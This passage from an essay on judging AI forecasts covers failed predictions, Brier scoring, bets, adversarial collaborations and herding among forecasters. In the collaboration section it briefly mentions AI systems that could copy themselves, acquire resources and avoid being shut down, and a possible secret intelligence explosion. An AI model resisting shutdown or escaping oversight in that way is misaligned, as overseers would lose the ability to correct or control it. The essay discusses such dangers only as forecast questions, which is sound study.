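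Believers have also made confident forecasts that failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of that year, but it didn't. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, correctly forecast that by then no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on.

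Judged by whether events came sooner or later than predicted, Kurzweil and *AI 2027* mostly gave dates that were too early, while Cotra, the superforecasters and most of the experts gave dates that were too late. We would see this pattern if each camp's wishes had biased its forecasts, but also if nobody had any wishes, because the people who give the earliest dates are always the most likely to be too early.

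A better test is whether the same people err in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned. A general wish for AI to do well, or badly, should have pushed both forecasts in the same direction.

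### Which forecasts people remember

A list of famous failed forecasts shows that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often they are. If one forecaster gets 10 of 100 predictions wrong and another gets 50 wrong, an article that quotes ten failures from each might make them look the same. Famous failures also tend to be the most extreme ones, because people rarely retell small errors, such as a date missed by eighteen months.

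The remedy is to score every forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and scores them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. Without probabilities, though, a 48% success rate is hard to judge. It would be excellent if the forecasters had thought each prediction about as likely as not, and poor if they had been sure.

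Deadlines can bias even a full list of forecasts. Suppose somebody in 2025 doubts that AI will do a certain thing by 2040. If AI does it in 2026, he is proved wrong at once, but if AI never does it, he can't be proved right until 2040. A tally of the questions settled so far therefore contains too many early successes for AI, such as the Millennium Prize question. Forecasts like Taelin's bias the tally the other way, because predictions of something enormous within a year are settled quickly and usually fail. A fair count would include the open questions and compare the number of events that have happened with the number the forecasters should have expected by now.

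### What success on capabilities supports

Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad gold medal has shown good judgement about AI and mathematics, but people who expect steady progress from bigger computers could have predicted it too. An intelligence explosion also requires that improvements to AI keep producing further improvements fast enough.

Suppose the teacher, who still puts the chance of an explosion at 20%, thinks that AI would have reached its present level in mathematics with probability 0.8 if an explosion is coming and 0.5 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so she should raise her estimate to about 29%. If she doubted an explosion mainly because she believed AI could never do original research, she should raise it further, since the proof undermines that belief. But if she already expected AI to be good at research and doubted that the returns would hold up, she should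 hardly change it.

The tournament supports this caution, because every correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term dangers was close to zero. The institute therefore can't tell readers to trust either the pessimists or the optimists based on their record so far.

Forecasters who accept the same measurements also disagree about what follows from them. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how society would change if AI research sped up in various ways. METR ran it because some people think automated research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a later round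 of its expert panel, with questions about the same mechanism. Forecasts like these will eventually be much better evidence about Good's argument than forecasts of exam scores, but most can't be checked yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 predictions, lists his predicted intelligence explosion of 2027–29 as pending.

### Dates, probabilities and scores

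Writing down a date makes it harder for a forecaster to reinterpret a prediction after the event. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) says he promised to review his predictions every New Year's Day for 32 years. He marks his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but readers can see the original wording and argue with him.

A probability adds a good deal, because it lets other people score the forecast. The usual method is the Brier score:

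Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. McLau's 60% for something that didn't happen scores 0.36.

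Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster really thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, which is 0.21. If she says 60% because that will get her on television, her expected score rises to 0.30. If she says 10% so as not to seem excitable, it rises to 0.25. (Some tables now use a rescaled version. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains one in which constant coin-flip guesses earn 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%.)

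In the tournament, individual superforecasters and experts easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Neither formula is subject to wishful thinking. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

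Scoring forecasts can only limit bias in people who care about their scores. A chief executive who needs to raise billions may accept a bad Brier score in 2030 to get the money now. A forecaster can also keep a good score by avoiding the questions where wishful thinking is most likely to mislead her.

### Bets

Bets can show how confident people are in their forecasts. Anyone who stakes $300 to win $100 should think the event at least 75% likely, so a person who claims to be certain but refuses those odds may be less sure than they say. The risk of losing money may also make people check a forecast they would otherwise just repeat.

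Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. These terms amount to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. Someone who badly needed a loan might accept them without expecting the world to end, so the bet is weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky believes than it looks. The sum is also small enough that someone might pay it for the publicity.

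Bets show who was confident, but they have not settled much about an intelligence explosion. The two sides must first agree on what would count as one, which is hard because that is part of their disagreement.

### When opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say in advance what would change their minds, which makes the result harder to explain away. The 2022 tournament was a step towards this approach, because it put experts and superforecasters on teams and offered prizes for accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the two groups would converge on good predictions, but the groups didn't.

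The institute then ran a more focused study with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned participants, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

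Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

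That result makes hidden wishes a less plausible explanation of the disagreement. The sceptics could contemplate a terrible future caused by AI, and their doubt was largely about whether it would come as soon as this century.

In late 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters tried a less formal exercise with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In a joint statement the two sides agreed that AI would soon master most existing tests but might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that a much stronger AGI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed about how likely such an AGI was in the near future. The exercise clarified the dispute more than it changed anybody's forecast. It also corrected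 some misconceptions, such as the idea that Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would be harmless however powerful it became.

### Herding and shared evidence

Forecasters read one another, so they can come to agree on a date through mutual influence. One commenter on Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in Bio Anchors in advance, and that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable. The commenter noted that she later shortened her forecast, in line with the community's shifting mood. She had attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations, not to events in the world.

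Alexander replied that he had become less inclined to believe this after looking into it. Only one suitable study of algorithms existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little choice, and rounding its figure up instead of down would still have left her date much too late. The commenter answered that her update listed about five changes to the model, none of them just a higher figure for algorithms, and that she could have made some of them the first time. Both points are reasonable, and the commenter conceded that the theory of social pressure is worryingly hard to disprove. The revision also came before the mood changed most, which was when ChatGPT was released.

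Agreement alone can't distinguish herding from shared evidence, because a hundred people who see the same dark cloud will all predict rain. The timing of revisions is a better clue. Evidence is probably responsible if forecasts change soon after a new measurement, and change most among the people it surprised most, but probably not if they change after a well-known person changes his mind or after a social event.

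A series of revisions can also show that forecasters are following a herd. Someone who is at 50% today and fully expects to be at 60% next month should already be at 60%. An honest forecaster's revisions should therefore be hard to predict, whereas people drifting slowly towards a fashionable view will keep moving in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that their forecast timelines grew longer during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in August, and the much bigger change came in November. The reversal after 2025 counts against a steady drift, but three moves in the same direction raise the question of whether the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

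Herding matters because a group of forecasters who think alike provides less information than its size suggests. If ten forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years and their errors are independent, the average of their dates will typically be wrong by about three years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they all read the same blogs, the average will typically be wrong by more than seven years, which is not much better than asking one of them.

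Researchers can reduce experts' influence on each other's forecasts by collecting the forecasts privately before any discussion, and by asking the same people the same question again later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey round that repeated, for the first time, a question its panel had answered in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues had found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. If that spread now shrinks and the forecasts become more accurate, the experts have learned something, but if accuracy doesn't improve, they have probably been listening to each other.

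Forecasters could also say what evidence would make them reverse a change to their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI systems that do research better than any human team in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. If METR later lowered its estimate of the speed-up from 2 to 1.3 and they kept the same dates, they would be relying on something other than that report.
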